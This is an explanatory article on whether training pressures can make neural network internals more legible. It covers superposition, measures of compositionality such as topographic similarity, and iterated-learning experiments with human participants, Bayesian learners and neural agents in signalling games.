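# Can training pressures make a neural network's internals more legible?

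## What legible internals are, and why ordinary training does not aim at them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. An automatic procedure sets the weights by correcting the program's mistakes on examples, and usually nobody can say what a particular weight is for. Interpretability research tries to find out. Most interpretability researchers try to explain a finished network. Others change how the network learns, hoping to make it easier to understand. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term post-hoc interpretability for explaining a finished model and intrinsic interpretability for building transparency in. It counts a design as intrinsic only if the model uses its readable parts to compute its output, so that changing those parts changes the output.

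The idea comes partly from linguistics. Researchers studying language evolution have found that invented languages can acquire reusable parts, something like words and endings, as they pass from one learner to the next. A network's internal activity has to carry information from the input to the output, so it is a kind of code, though not a language. Experiments can test whether similar pressures, or more direct ones, make that code easier for people to read, but some terms need to be defined first.

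### Weights, activations and the loss

Take a small network with one hidden layer. The input is a list of numbers, x. The network multiplies x by a table of weights, W₁, and passes each result through a simple function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. It then multiplies what comes out by a second table, W₂, to get its prediction:

h = ReLU(W₁x), prediction = W₂h

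The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations, which are the numbers in h, change with every input. Each entry of h is one neuron's activation, and the whole list is the network's hidden representation of that input. Large language models stack many such layers and alternate them with attention layers, which move information between words. A network's internals are its weights and the activations they produce between input and output.

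Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a researcher can record every weight and every activation at every step of training. The network's internals are still hard to understand because they are complex.

Training lowers the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the right answers. The weights affect the loss only through the predictions, so networks with different internals can have the same loss. Suppose a network, with the ReLU left out for now, takes two numbers, c for an object's colour and s for its shape, and has to report both. A tidy network has one neuron equal to c and another equal to s, and copies them to the output. A tangled network has one neuron equal to c + s and another equal to c − s, and recovers c as half their sum and s as half their difference. Both networks make the same predictions on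 every input, so they have the same loss. But increasing the value of one neuron changes only one of the outputs in the tidy network, and both in the tangled one.

The same trick works in real models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, note that you can apply an invertible linear transformation to a language model's word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words, and undo it in the next set of weights. The model behaves exactly as before, but the individual dimensions of its embeddings mean something else. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, collect many such transformations, including one for attention layers. Some of them, such as swapping two neurons, or doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it, preserve each neuron's meaning. Mixing neurons together changes what each one means.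 A function like ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately, blocks most exact mixing, so researchers have some reason to look for meaning in single neurons there and little reason to look for it in single dimensions of an embedding.

Even so, the function a network computes leaves much of its hidden representation undetermined. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived the complete set of optimal solutions for two-layer linear networks. They found that the same function is compatible with almost any hidden representation, and illustrated this with one in which the plotted items draw an elephant. They then trained a ReLU network on handwritten digits and reshaped its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any image in the training set.

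In the linear networks that Braun and colleagues analysed, tangled solutions need not do worse on new data. Neither low error on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs narrows the choice of representation, but robustness to noise in the weights does. Small random errors in the weights do more harm when the hidden activations and the output weights are large, so the most robust solutions keep both small. These solutions all represent the inputs with the same pattern of similarities, which the training data determine. Weight noise is thus a first example of a training pressure, meaning a feature of training that favours some solutions over others that perform equally well. But it does rather little to make neurons readable, because the tangled network above withstands weight noise exactly as well as the tidy one once its sum and difference are divided by √2 and its readout is adjusted to match.

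*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw visually identical skulls but differ internally. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so its entire behaviour can be seen as a single picture, and so can the activity of each hidden neuron. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking favourites from fifteen variants, with no target in mind. Kumar and colleagues gave the second network the same layered architecture and trained it to reproduce the skull by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and changing a single weight may make the skull wink or open its mouth. In the second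 network, no symmetry appears until the output, and changing single weights smears the image.

Kumar and colleagues still found disorder in the second network when they tried an alternative set of axes and when they varied the weights along random directions. These checks address the objection that the network might hold the same tidy features in a rotated form, such as c + s and c − s. The demonstration is striking, but it rests on the skull and two other images, in very small networks that people had selected by eye. Kumar and colleagues label the extension to large language models a hypothesis.

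Ordinary training also does not pick among the possible solutions at random. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) reports that the early layers of one network could be joined to the later layers of another, even when the two had been trained from different random starting points on different samples of data. This suggests that gradient descent tends to arrive at essentially the same internal representation each time. This bias need not favor readable representations, since two networks can share a tangled representation as easily as a tidy one.

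### Superposition: when the tangle predicts better

In the colour-and-shape example, both arrangements had the same loss. In another case, which is probably more important in practice, the tangled arrangement has the lower loss.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest version. A feature is a property of the input that a network might represent. Suppose two features, f₁ and f₂, are each independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network has only one number, h, in which to store them. The tidy choice stores f₁ in h and always reports f₂ as absent, which is wrong with probability p. The alternative stores the difference, h = f₁ − f₂, and reads the features back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If at most one feature is present, both readings are exact. If both are present, they cancel to give h = 0, and the network wrongly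 reports both as absent. These two errors occur with probability p², so the expected number of errors is 2p².

When p is 0.1, the tidy scheme makes 0.1 errors per input on average and the shared scheme makes 0.02. When p is 0.01, the tidy scheme makes fifty times as many errors as the shared one. Sharing reduces errors only if each feature is present less than half the time. The shared scheme needs the ReLU, because the best purely linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

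A network in superposition stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Elhage and colleagues saw this emerge when they trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, the networks stored extra ones as overlapping directions. Five directions can form a regular pentagon in a plane, with neighbours 72° apart. If two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, a reading along either direction gives 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates. The extra 0.31 is interference, which is tolerable as long as few features are present together.

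If we rotate the pentagon so that the first feature lies along the first neuron's axis, that neuron responds to the five features with 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. It is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. To make both neurons monosemantic, the network would have to drop three features or add three neurons. So a pressure towards one concept per neuron can raise the network's loss or require a larger network, and this effect is likely to be largest where features are numerous and rare. The text that language models process has many rare features. For example, most sentences do not mention any given person.

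Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition. The neurons c + s and c − s are polysemantic even though their network had enough room for its features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways.

### What people mean by legible

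Researchers who report that a network has become more legible may have measured quite different things.

Sometimes they mean that a representation lines up with factors they already know. If they generated a set of pictures by varying colour and shape, they can check whether separate parts of the hidden representation track colour and shape. This check requires knowing the factors in advance, and it shows only that the information is there in a convenient form. A layer could represent colour clearly while later layers make no use of it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The lowest is that some decoder can find the feature, and the highest is an account that predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to. They treat recovering a feature and showing its causal role as separate achievements.

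Sometimes the claim concerns a circuit, the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe two tests for a proposed circuit. The behaviour should disappear when the circuit is disabled, and it should persist when the activity of everything else is replaced with reference values. Some researchers use circuit size as a measure of legibility because a circuit with few parts gives a reader less to examine. But size alone does not show what the parts do, and a circuit of only ten polysemantic neurons can still be very hard to understand.

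The most demanding claim is that an explanation lets a person predict what will happen when someone changes a part of the network. Barez and colleagues propose measuring a version of this directly by comparing how often people correctly predict a model's behaviour with and without the explanation. Such studies are expensive. The skull experiments come close to this kind of test, since the effect of a weight in the Picbreeder network is easy to describe, but making sense of an effect afterwards is easier than predicting it.

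Legibility in the full sense is the ability to say what a part of a network does and predict what changing it will do. Small circuits and alignment with known factors are better treated as evidence of this kind of legibility. They often help, but either can be present without it.

### Compositional codes and topographic similarity

Research on language uses a different standard, which is whether a code has parts. In a compositional code, a signal's meaning follows from its parts and how they are combined. A holistic code gives each meaning its own signal, with no reusable parts. A degenerate code uses one signal for several meanings.

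*Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) includes an example small enough to check by hand. There are four objects (blue box, red box, blue circle, red circle) and four messages (aa, ab, ba, bb). Each object can receive any message, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible codes. Of these, 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 are unambiguous, with a different message for every object. Eight of the 24 are compositional, with one letter position for colour and the other for shape. There are two ways to assign the positions, two ways to assign letters to colours and two ways to assign letters to shapes. The other 16 unambiguous codes are holistic. The remaining 232 codes are degenerate to some degree, and four of them use the same message for every object.

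Topographic similarity, which Ren and colleagues call topological similarity, measures the difference. It is the correlation, across all pairs of objects, between how far apart the objects are and how far apart their messages are. The distance between objects can be the number of attributes on which they differ, and the distance between messages can be the number of single-letter edits needed to turn one into the other. The table applies this measure to three example codes from Ren and colleagues, the last of which marks colour and ignores shape.

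| Pair of objects | Object distance | Compositional code | Holistic code | Colour-only code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue box, red box | 1 | aa, ba: 1 | ba, aa: 1 | aa, bb: 2 |
| blue box, blue circle | 1 | aa, ab: 1 | ba, ab: 2 | aa, aa: 0 |
| blue box, red circle | 2 | aa, bb: 2 | ba, bb: 1 | aa, bb: 2 |
| red box, blue circle | 2 | ba, ab: 2 | aa, ab: 1 | bb, aa: 2 |
| red box, red circle | 1 | ba, bb: 1 | aa, bb: 2 | bb, bb: 0 |
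| blue circle, red circle | 1 | ab, bb: 1 | ab, bb: 1 | aa, bb: 2 |
| **Topographic similarity** | | **1** | **−0.5** | **0.5** |

For the compositional code, the two columns of distances match exactly, so the correlation is 1. For the holistic code, both columns average 4/3. The products of each pair's deviations from that average add up to −2/3, and the squared deviations in each column add up to 4/3, so the correlation is (−2/3)/(4/3) = −0.5. All 16 holistic codes score the same, because each gives its most different messages to objects that share an attribute.

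Ren and colleagues report 0.5 for this code rather than −0.5, most likely because they correlated the full four-by-four tables of distances, which gives 0.5. The full tables include the zero distance from each object to itself. These zeros are present for every code, so they raise the score.

The colour-only code has higher topographic similarity than every holistic code, even though it cannot tell a blue box from a blue circle and the holistic codes identify each object perfectly. Topographic similarity therefore means little without a separate check that the code distinguishes the objects. The score is undefined for the four codes that use one message throughout, because their message distances never vary and the correlation would require dividing by zero.

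A high score also does not make a code readable. Someone who intercepts the message "ba" from the compositional code cannot tell what it means without a key that links positions to attributes and letters to values. Finding the key is easy for colour and shape, but harder when the parts of the code do not correspond to anything people have a word for. Barez and colleagues stress that a network's concepts need not have a natural human description.

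The holistic code in the table shows how this can happen. Its second letter marks shape, with a for box and b for circle. Its first letter is b for the blue box and the red circle, and a for the other two objects. So the code does have parts, but one of them stands for an odd property shared by blue boxes and red circles. Recomputing the object distances from shape and that property raises the score from −0.5 to 1, even though the code has not changed. Topographic similarity measures structure relative to the attributes the experimenter chose, so an experimenter who did not think of the odd property would conclude that the code had no structure.

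### From messages to internals

The codes in these experiments are messages between agents. In Ren and colleagues' work, one network sees an object and sends a short string of symbols, another must pick out the object from several candidates, and new networks learn from their predecessors' messages over many generations. The score compares objects with messages and does not use either network's hidden activations.

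The argument about c + s and c − s also applies to the speaker. Rearranging a speaker's hidden layers in any way that preserves its outputs leaves every message, and hence the topographic similarity, unchanged. A speaker could therefore send perfectly compositional messages even if its hidden layers were tangled. An argument from structured messages to legible internals needs a further step, such as measuring the hidden layers themselves or intervening on them.

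The step has some justification. A speaker and a listener connected end to end form one larger network, with the message as a layer in the middle, so the experiments can be seen as studying internals. But that layer is very unusual, because it passes only a few symbols from a small alphabet. An ordinary hidden layer passes hundreds or thousands of continuous values, so a pressure that works on the message may have no effect there.

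## Artificial languages passed between people in the laboratory

In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described experiments in which one person studied a picture or a story and reproduced it from memory, the next person did the same with that reproduction, and so on down a chain. Smith (2025), in *Iterated Learning*, recounts how linguists, most notably Simon Kirby, rediscovered the method in the late 1990s. Kirby used it to study how languages change as people learn them. Everyone learns a language from people who learned theirs the same way, a process called iterated learning.

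At the time, a common explanation for compositional language was biological. People who could combine words into new messages communicated better, so natural selection favoured brains equipped to do it. Kirby suspected that passing a language from one learner to the next could produce much of this structure by itself. Learners hear only a small part of what a language can express, so an arbitrary name survives only if the next learner happens to hear it, whereas a learner can work out a name built from familiar parts. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) gives the example of "cyan pentagon", a phrase that appears nowhere in Google's corpus of books but that any English speaker understands.

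### Simulated learners and the transmission bottleneck

Kirby and others first tested the idea in computer simulations. The first agent started with random pairings of signals and meanings, and each later agent learned from signals the previous one produced. Kirby's early agents inferred symbolic grammars, while other researchers used neural networks or agents that stored examples. Compositional codes emerged in many of these simulations, but only when each learner saw a limited sample of the language, a constraint called the transmission bottleneck.

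Kirby isolates the effect with a very simple model in *The Evolution of Meaning-space Structure through Iterated Learning*. There are 100 objects, and each learner gets 50 examples, drawn at random with repeats. A learner of a holistic language can name only the objects it has seen, and 50 draws cover about 40 of the 100. The share of objects with a name fell to 45% after one generation, 22% after two and zero after eight. In the compositional version, each object has eight features with two possible values, so a learner needs to learn only 16 parts, one for each feature value. Each part appears in roughly half of the examples, so every generation could name every object.

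This model explains why a compositional language lasts, but it assumes learners already know how to split signals into parts. In *Learning biases and language evolution*, Smith started from random signals instead. Each agent was a small network that connected whole and partial meanings to whole and partial signals. When learners saw the whole language, they memorised it, and the codes were still holistic after 200 generations. When learners saw about 60% of it, the final codes were all highly compositional. Learners extended chance regularities in the previous agent's output to objects they had not seen, which gave later agents more evidence for those regularities.

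Smith then varied how the agents learned. A rule with four settings determined how a connection changed when both of its ends were active, only one was, or neither was. Each setting had three possible values, which gave 81 rules. With 63 of these rules, an agent could not learn a compositional code even after seeing all of it. With another 16, an agent could learn the code but a chain of agents could not maintain it. Only two rules let a chain build a compositional code from random signals. Both favoured one signal per meaning, one meaning per signal, and links between parts over links between wholes. Smith found biases against synonyms and ambiguous words in all the earlier simulations that had produced structure. The bottleneck therefore helped only agents that already had these biases.

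### Twenty-seven pictures and an alien language

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, ran the same kind of chain with people. They told participants they were learning an alien language whose words named 27 pictures, one for each combination of three shapes, three colours and three motions. The first person in each chain studied random words of two to four syllables.

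Each participant studied 14 of the 27 pictures with their words, seeing each pair six times, and then typed a word for each of the 27. These answers became the language for the next participant, who studied a new random selection of 14 pictures. Participants did not know that their answers would go to anyone else, and many did not notice that the test included pictures they had not studied, so they were trying to copy the language rather than improve it.

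Kirby and colleagues ran four chains of ten people. The languages became much easier to learn. The average difference between one person's words and the next person's, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.75 between the start and the end of the chains. Some participants reproduced all 27 of their predecessor's words, including those they had never seen. But the languages became easier to learn because they lost words. Each chain started with 27 distinct words, and the four chains ended with two, four, five and four. In one chain, everything that moved horizontally was "tuge", everything that spiralled was "poi", and bouncing objects had a different word for each shape. Such a system is easy to learn from 14 examples, but it provides no way to distinguish a red square from a blue one.

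In the second experiment, Kirby and colleagues added a filter. If a participant had used one word for several pictures, the experimenters kept one of those pictures at random and removed the others from the next person's study set. Participants could not have known about the filter. Four new chains ended with 16, 12, 12 and 23 distinct words, and in some of the languages the words developed meaningful parts. *Iterated learning and the evolution of language* (Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, 2014) shows one language in which "ne-" meant black and "la-" blue, "-ho-" meant circle and "-ki-" triangle, and "-plo" meant bouncing and "-pilu" spiralling, so a black bouncing circle was "nehoplo".

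None of the four chains ended with a separate word for every picture, so participants kept reintroducing ambiguity and the filter kept removing it. Learnability also improved less than in the first experiment, with the error falling by 0.43 instead of 0.75.

Kirby and colleagues measured structure by topographic similarity, the correlation described in the previous section, and expressed it as the number of standard deviations above the value expected from random assignments of the same words. This score rose by an average of 5.6 in the first experiment and 6.8 in the second. The measure therefore barely distinguishes the two experiments, for the reason the colour-only code illustrated earlier.

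The evidence from four chains is also thin. In the second experiment, the rise in structure varied a lot between chains and was statistically significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-sided test. *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* cites a later replication by Beckner and colleagues that had more statistical power.

The languages participants already spoke probably explain part of the result, since people who speak a compositional language know to look for word parts. But participants in both experiments had this knowledge, and only the filtered chains developed a system of prefixes and endings.

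### Compression and communication

The filter imitated a pressure that real languages get from use, since a listener has to know which thing the speaker means. In *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (2015), Kirby, Tamariz, Cornish and Smith replaced the filter with communication. As Kirby describes the experiment, it used 12 pictures that combined three shapes with four textures. Two people learned the same language and then took turns at a signalling game. One typed a word for a picture, and the other had to pick that picture from several. A new pair then learned one partner's final words. For comparison, other pairs stayed together and kept playing.

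Compositional languages emerged in the chains, with one part of each word for the shape and another for the texture. The pairs that stayed together mostly kept the random, holistic language they had started with.

Counting dictionary entries helps to explain the pattern. A language for the 12 pictures needs one entry if every picture has the same word, seven if each shape and each texture has its own word part (plus a rule for their order), and 12 if every picture has its own unrelated word. New learners with little data do best with the shortest description, so learning alone pushes the language towards a single word, as in the first 2008 experiment. Communication rules out the single word, because the listener would have to guess, but it does not favour seven entries over 12, since both languages identify every picture. When newcomers must both learn the language and communicate with it,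 the seven-entry language is the shortest one that works.

The lasting pairs had little reason to shorten their code. The 2015 paper's explanation, as summarised by Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019), is that partners became so familiar with their words that a more systematic code offered them no benefit. But these pairs began with an unambiguous code, so their results show that communication can leave a holistic code in place and are weaker evidence of what people would invent from scratch. In *Function shapes form*, Mankewitz and Hawkins had pairs communicate about shapes assembled from parts, and they attribute compositionality to the needs of communication. So communication alone probably doesn't always produce holistic codes.

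Smith, Tamariz and Kirby (2013), in *Linguistic structure is an evolutionary trade-off between simplicity and expressivity*, had already separated the two pressures in a simulation. It used four meanings and four two-letter words, which allow the same 256 codes as the boxes and circles in the previous section. The agents preferred codes with short descriptions, and the chains started from holistic codes. To create a pressure to communicate, Smith and colleagues made speakers avoid ambiguous words. If a word fits *a* of the three meanings in play, its weight is

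0.95 × (1/*a*)^γ

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The other three words share a weight of 0.05. With γ = 0, a speaker uses the correct word 95% of the time even if it fits everything. With γ = 3, this falls to about 70% when the word fits two of the meanings and to 41% when it fits all three. Speakers of a degenerate code therefore keep producing other words, and their learners get poor evidence that the code has only one.

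When each generation had new learners but there was no penalty, most of the final codes were degenerate. When the same pair continued throughout and the penalty applied, the holistic codes persisted. Compositional codes dominated only when there were both new learners and the penalty.

The simulation also defined structure peculiarly, counting a code as compositional only if the first letter stood for the first feature. As Smith and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, the paper's example of a holistic code is compositional with the letters in the opposite order. They adopted the restriction to keep the simulation small. Both codes are equally systematic to a human reader, but the agents treated one as simple and the other as arbitrary, and the chains ended up with the one treated as simple.

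### What a chain of Bayesian learners converges to

In 2007, Griffiths and Kalish, in *Language evolution by iterated learning with Bayesian agents*, worked out mathematically how the result depends on the learner's preferences. Their learner starts with a prior, P(h), which is the probability it gives each language h before hearing anything. After hearing data d, it uses Bayes' rule to update this to a posterior:

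P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) P(h)

P(d | h) is the probability that a speaker of language h would have produced the data d. The learner then adopts one language and produces data for the next learner.

If each learner samples its language from its posterior, it adopts a language with 70% posterior probability 70% of the time. Griffiths and Kalish proved that a chain of such learners converges to the prior. After enough generations, the chance that a learner speaks a given language equals its prior probability, whatever the first language was.

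Suppose the current speaker's language is distributed according to the prior. The speaker's language and data then have the joint probability P(h) P(d | h). The next learner sees the same data and draws its language from P(h | d), which is also the distribution of the speaker's language given those data. So the learner's language follows the prior too, as does every later learner's. The chain can reach this distribution from any starting point only if it can move between all the languages. If every speaker of some language passes it on perfectly, a chain that reaches that language never leaves it.

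When learners sample a language, the amount of data affects how quickly the chain reaches its final distribution, but not the distribution itself. If they always adopt the most probable language instead, the chain can exaggerate the prior. This difference in how learners choose explains why the bottleneck mattered so much in the simulations.

Take two languages, A and B, and suppose the prior gives A 60%. Speakers of A say "x" 70% of the time and "y" 30%, and speakers of B do the reverse. Each learner hears two utterances and adopts the more probable language. After "x" twice it chooses A, and after "y" twice it chooses B. After one of each, the data favour neither language, so the prior decides and the learner chooses A. A speaker of A says "y" twice 9% of the time, so A changes to B with probability 0.09. A speaker of B says "y" twice 49% of the time, so B changes to A with probability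 0.51. In the long run, the share of A is

0.51 / (0.51 + 0.09) = 0.85

A 60% prior preference becomes an 85% majority. A prior of 51% or 80% would give the same result, because the prior matters only when the data are tied. Kirby likewise reports that in a larger model of regular and irregular languages, the strength of the bias made no difference, and smaller samples made the languages more regular. In the two-language example, however, a smaller sample does not always help A. Four utterances give it 81%, but a single utterance gives it only 50%, because there are no ties for the prior to break.

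Nobody has settled which kind of learner people resemble. Kirby, Griffiths and Smith recommended in their 2014 review that experimenters investigate this. Either way, repeated transmission moves a language towards what its learners find easy, and in some conditions it turns a slight preference into a near-universal feature. Smith notes that most of this work assumes all learners share the same biases, and that the outcome for mixed populations is still unknown.

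The human chains show signs of preferences specific to humans. In the first 2008 experiment, the languages in all four chains eventually stopped distinguishing colours but kept some distinctions of shape or motion. Kirby and colleagues link this to a known tendency to expect words to refer to shapes. Other species have their own preferences. Kirby describes chains of zebra finches that began with the abnormal song of a male raised in isolation and produced a song close to that of wild finches after four generations. In chains of baboons that copied patterns of four lit squares on a grid, the patterns came to consist largely of a few connected shapes, which were easier to copy as a set.

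Researchers have since run such chains with neural networks, and others have studied what happens to language models trained on the output of earlier ones. A network also has biases, which depend on its architecture and training procedure. Griffiths and Kalish's proof does not show that these biases favour codes that people find simple, so human-like structure is assured only when the learners are similar enough to humans.

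## Iterated learning with neural agents

Whether iterated learning gives neural networks a compositional code depends on which codes they learn easily. Ren and colleagues suspected that networks, like people, would learn compositional codes more easily than holistic ones, and designed a training procedure, neural iterated learning, to exploit this difference. In their signalling game, the procedure raised the topographic similarity of the messages from about 0.3 to more than 0.9.

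The game has 64 objects, one for each combination of two attributes with eight values each, such as eight colours and eight shapes. The speaker describes one of them in two or three letters, and the listener has to pick it out from several candidates. The two agents are separate networks with different designs. Each generation goes through five steps:

1. Ren and colleagues replace both agents with new networks that have random weights.
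2. The new speaker trains briefly on the previous speaker's messages, each paired with the object it named. Each update makes the recorded message more likely for that object.
3. The new listener trains on the new speaker's messages while the speaker's weights stay fixed. When the listener picks the right object, the update makes that choice more likely in future.
4. The two agents play the game together, and both learn from their successes.
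5. The speaker names every object, and the resulting list becomes the training data for the next speaker.

The first speaker learns from random messages, and the cycle runs for 80 generations.

Step 2 favours codes that are quick to learn. Step 4 serves the same purpose as the filter in the 2008 human experiment, because the agents often lose the game when a message is ambiguous. Step 3 protects what the speaker has just learned. When Ren and colleagues left out step 3, topographic similarity fell at the start of play, probably because the speaker was adapting to a listener that chose at random.

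In the human chains, the bottleneck was the number of pictures each person studied. Here the list covers all the objects, and the bottleneck is how long the new speaker trains.

### Why brief training favours regular codes

Ren and colleagues first taught untrained agents ready-made languages. One was perfectly compositional, and another assigned the same messages to objects at random, which gave a topographic similarity of 0.21. Both speakers and listeners learned the compositional language faster.

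A very simple speaker shows where such a difference can come from. For each of the four objects from the first section (blue box, red box, blue circle, red circle), it chooses the first letter by adding a number for the colour to a number for the shape. A positive total favours b and a negative total favours a. All four numbers start at zero, so both letters are equally likely at first. Each training example moves the two numbers it involves by half a step, up if the correct letter is b and down if it is a.

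In the compositional code, the first letter is *a* for both blue objects and *b* for both red objects. After one pass through the four examples, the number for blue has fallen twice, to −1, and the number for red has risen twice, to +1. The numbers for box and circle have each risen once and fallen once, so they are back at zero. The speaker now favours the correct letter for every object.

In the holistic code from the first section, the first letter is b for the blue box and the red circle, and a for the other two. Each of the four numbers goes up once and down once, so the speaker learns nothing about this letter. More training would not help, because no four numbers can produce this pattern. The totals for the blue box and the red circle would both have to be positive, and the totals for the red box and the blue circle both negative. But both pairs have the same sum, blue + red + box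 + circle. Each of the 16 holistic codes has exactly one letter with this kind of pattern.

A network with a hidden layer can learn the holistic code by forming units that respond to combinations of colour and shape, but this usually takes more updates. Ren and colleagues make the related argument that updating their speaker on one object also changes its messages for similar objects. These side effects tend to help when the code is compositional and more often interfere when it is holistic.

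If a speaker learns the regular part of a language first, stopping its training early removes some of the exceptions. Suppose the previous speaker named 60 objects by a rule and four by special words. A briefly trained successor may have learned the rule but not yet the special words, so it names some of those four by the rule. The next speaker then learns from a list with fewer exceptions. Ren and colleagues observed this kind of effect when a speaker learned an irregular language. The topographic similarity of its messages first rose above that of the language it was learning, then fell back to match it as training continued.

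Zhou, Vani and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in what a speaker forgets (*Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, 2022). They taught a speaker names for 32 objects, half from a compositional language and half from a scrambled version of it. They then damaged copies of the speaker by zeroing some of its weights or replacing them with random ones. Every kind of damage they tried removed more of the scrambled names than of the compositional names. They therefore view the brief training in step 2 as a form of selective forgetting.

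Training for too short a time also causes problems, because the new speaker then inherits almost nothing. Ren and colleagues varied the number of rounds in step 2, with these results:

| Speaker's training rounds | Share of games won, last ten generations | Topographic similarity, first ten generations | Topographic similarity, last ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
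| 200 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 800 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 1,500 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 8,000 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.84 |

With 100 rounds, the agents could barely play the game because each pair was starting almost from scratch. Too much training did far less damage than too little. Even with 8,000 rounds, topographic similarity reached 0.84, compared with about 0.3 for agents that were never reset. Under the explanation above, perfect copying would produce almost no improvement, so either the speakers still made errors when copying their predecessors or another part of the procedure was also helping.

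### Objects the agents had not seen

A compositional code should let agents communicate about new combinations of familiar attributes. Ren and colleagues tested this by leaving some of the 64 objects out of training. In some runs, they also reset only one of the two agents to see which reset mattered. The table gives the share of games won on the objects left out.

| Objects left out | No resets | Listener reset only | Speaker reset only | Both reset |
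|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Resets only slightly reduced agents' success on familiar objects. With 32 objects left out of training, agents won 97% of games on the training objects when both were reset and 99.5% with no resets. Without resets, the agents invented a code that worked for the training objects but was nearly useless for the others. Resetting uses more computation, since every generation has to relearn the language.

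Topographic similarity and success on new objects had a correlation of 0.93 across many settings of the training lengths. This is weaker evidence for a link than it appears, because some settings trained the speaker for as few as 60 rounds. Agents in those runs probably could not play well even with familiar objects, so some of the correlation may only reflect the difference between runs that worked and runs that failed. The next section covers the separate dispute over whether agents need a compositional code to handle new combinations.

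Resetting only the listener did nothing for new objects here, but it may have had some effect in a more recent experiment. Kaszyński (2026), in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, trained networks to communicate about videos of a ball that slides down a ramp and bounces. Listeners had to work out which of two balls was more elastic and which had more friction. The speaker was never reset, but it had to communicate with three listeners that were all reset every 40 passes through the data. In 43 of 80 runs (54%), one of the two symbols in the message mainly tracked elasticity and the other mainly tracked friction, compared with 20% of runs without iterated learning. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the resets, because the runs with resets also had extra listeners.

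Kaszyński also trained a new listener to judge from one speaker's messages whether the first ball's elasticity was greater than the second ball's friction. Blanking the symbol for the first ball's elasticity lowered accuracy by 14.7 percentage points, while blanking the symbol for its friction, which was irrelevant to the question, lowered it by 0.4. Someone who knew what each symbol stood for could have predicted this, so the messages pass a fairly demanding test of legibility. The test covered only the messages, not the speaker's hidden layers, and the speaker came from the half of the runs that had worked.

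### Larger alphabets and ambiguous teachers

Compositional codes are extremely rare among possible codes. With an alphabet of eight letters, there are 64 two-letter messages, one for each object, and about 10⁸⁹ ways to assign messages to objects without ambiguity. Only 2 × (8!)², or about 3.3 billion, of these are compositional. A larger alphabet or a longer message makes them even rarer.

Ren and colleagues found that the procedure handled this well. With two-letter messages, late topographic similarity fell from 0.99 with an alphabet of eight to 0.79 with an alphabet of 72. With three-letter messages, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 and showed no clear trend. Success on new objects stayed between 68% and 91%, compared with about 15% without resets.

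They also tried to make the agents' language ambiguous. In one test, each new speaker first learned a language that used the same message for every object. In another, more than half of each new speaker's training data came from such a language. In both cases, topographic similarity and success on new objects stayed well above their levels without resets. Playing the game evidently provides enough pressure against ambiguity, at least with 64 objects.

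### How the input describes the objects

The compositional code was easy for the simple speaker above because the speaker's input had separate numbers for colour and shape. If the input instead had a separate unit for each of the four objects, every code would be equally easy. If the input described each object by its shape and by whether the object was either a blue box or a red circle, the holistic code would be the easy one. The codes that are easy for the speaker are those that follow the divisions in its input, whether or not those divisions are colour and shape.

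Ren and colleagues' agents received objects already divided into two attributes. Each attribute had eight input units, one for each possible value, and only the unit for the object's value was switched on. The results therefore showed that a network can preserve a given division in its messages, which is easier than discovering the division.

In *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2019) varied the input format directly. Their speakers had to communicate how many objects of two kinds, A and B, were in a collection, with up to five of each. The input was either the two numbers stated separately, a picture of the objects, or an unordered list with one entry per object. In the list version, a collection of two As and three Bs had five entries, and the network had to count each kind itself.

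Compositional codes developed with the separate numbers and, less perfectly, with the pictures, but not with the lists. The picture result is encouraging because nobody had divided the pictures into attributes for the network. Guo and colleagues report only one run for each format, though they say the results varied little in earlier exploratory runs.

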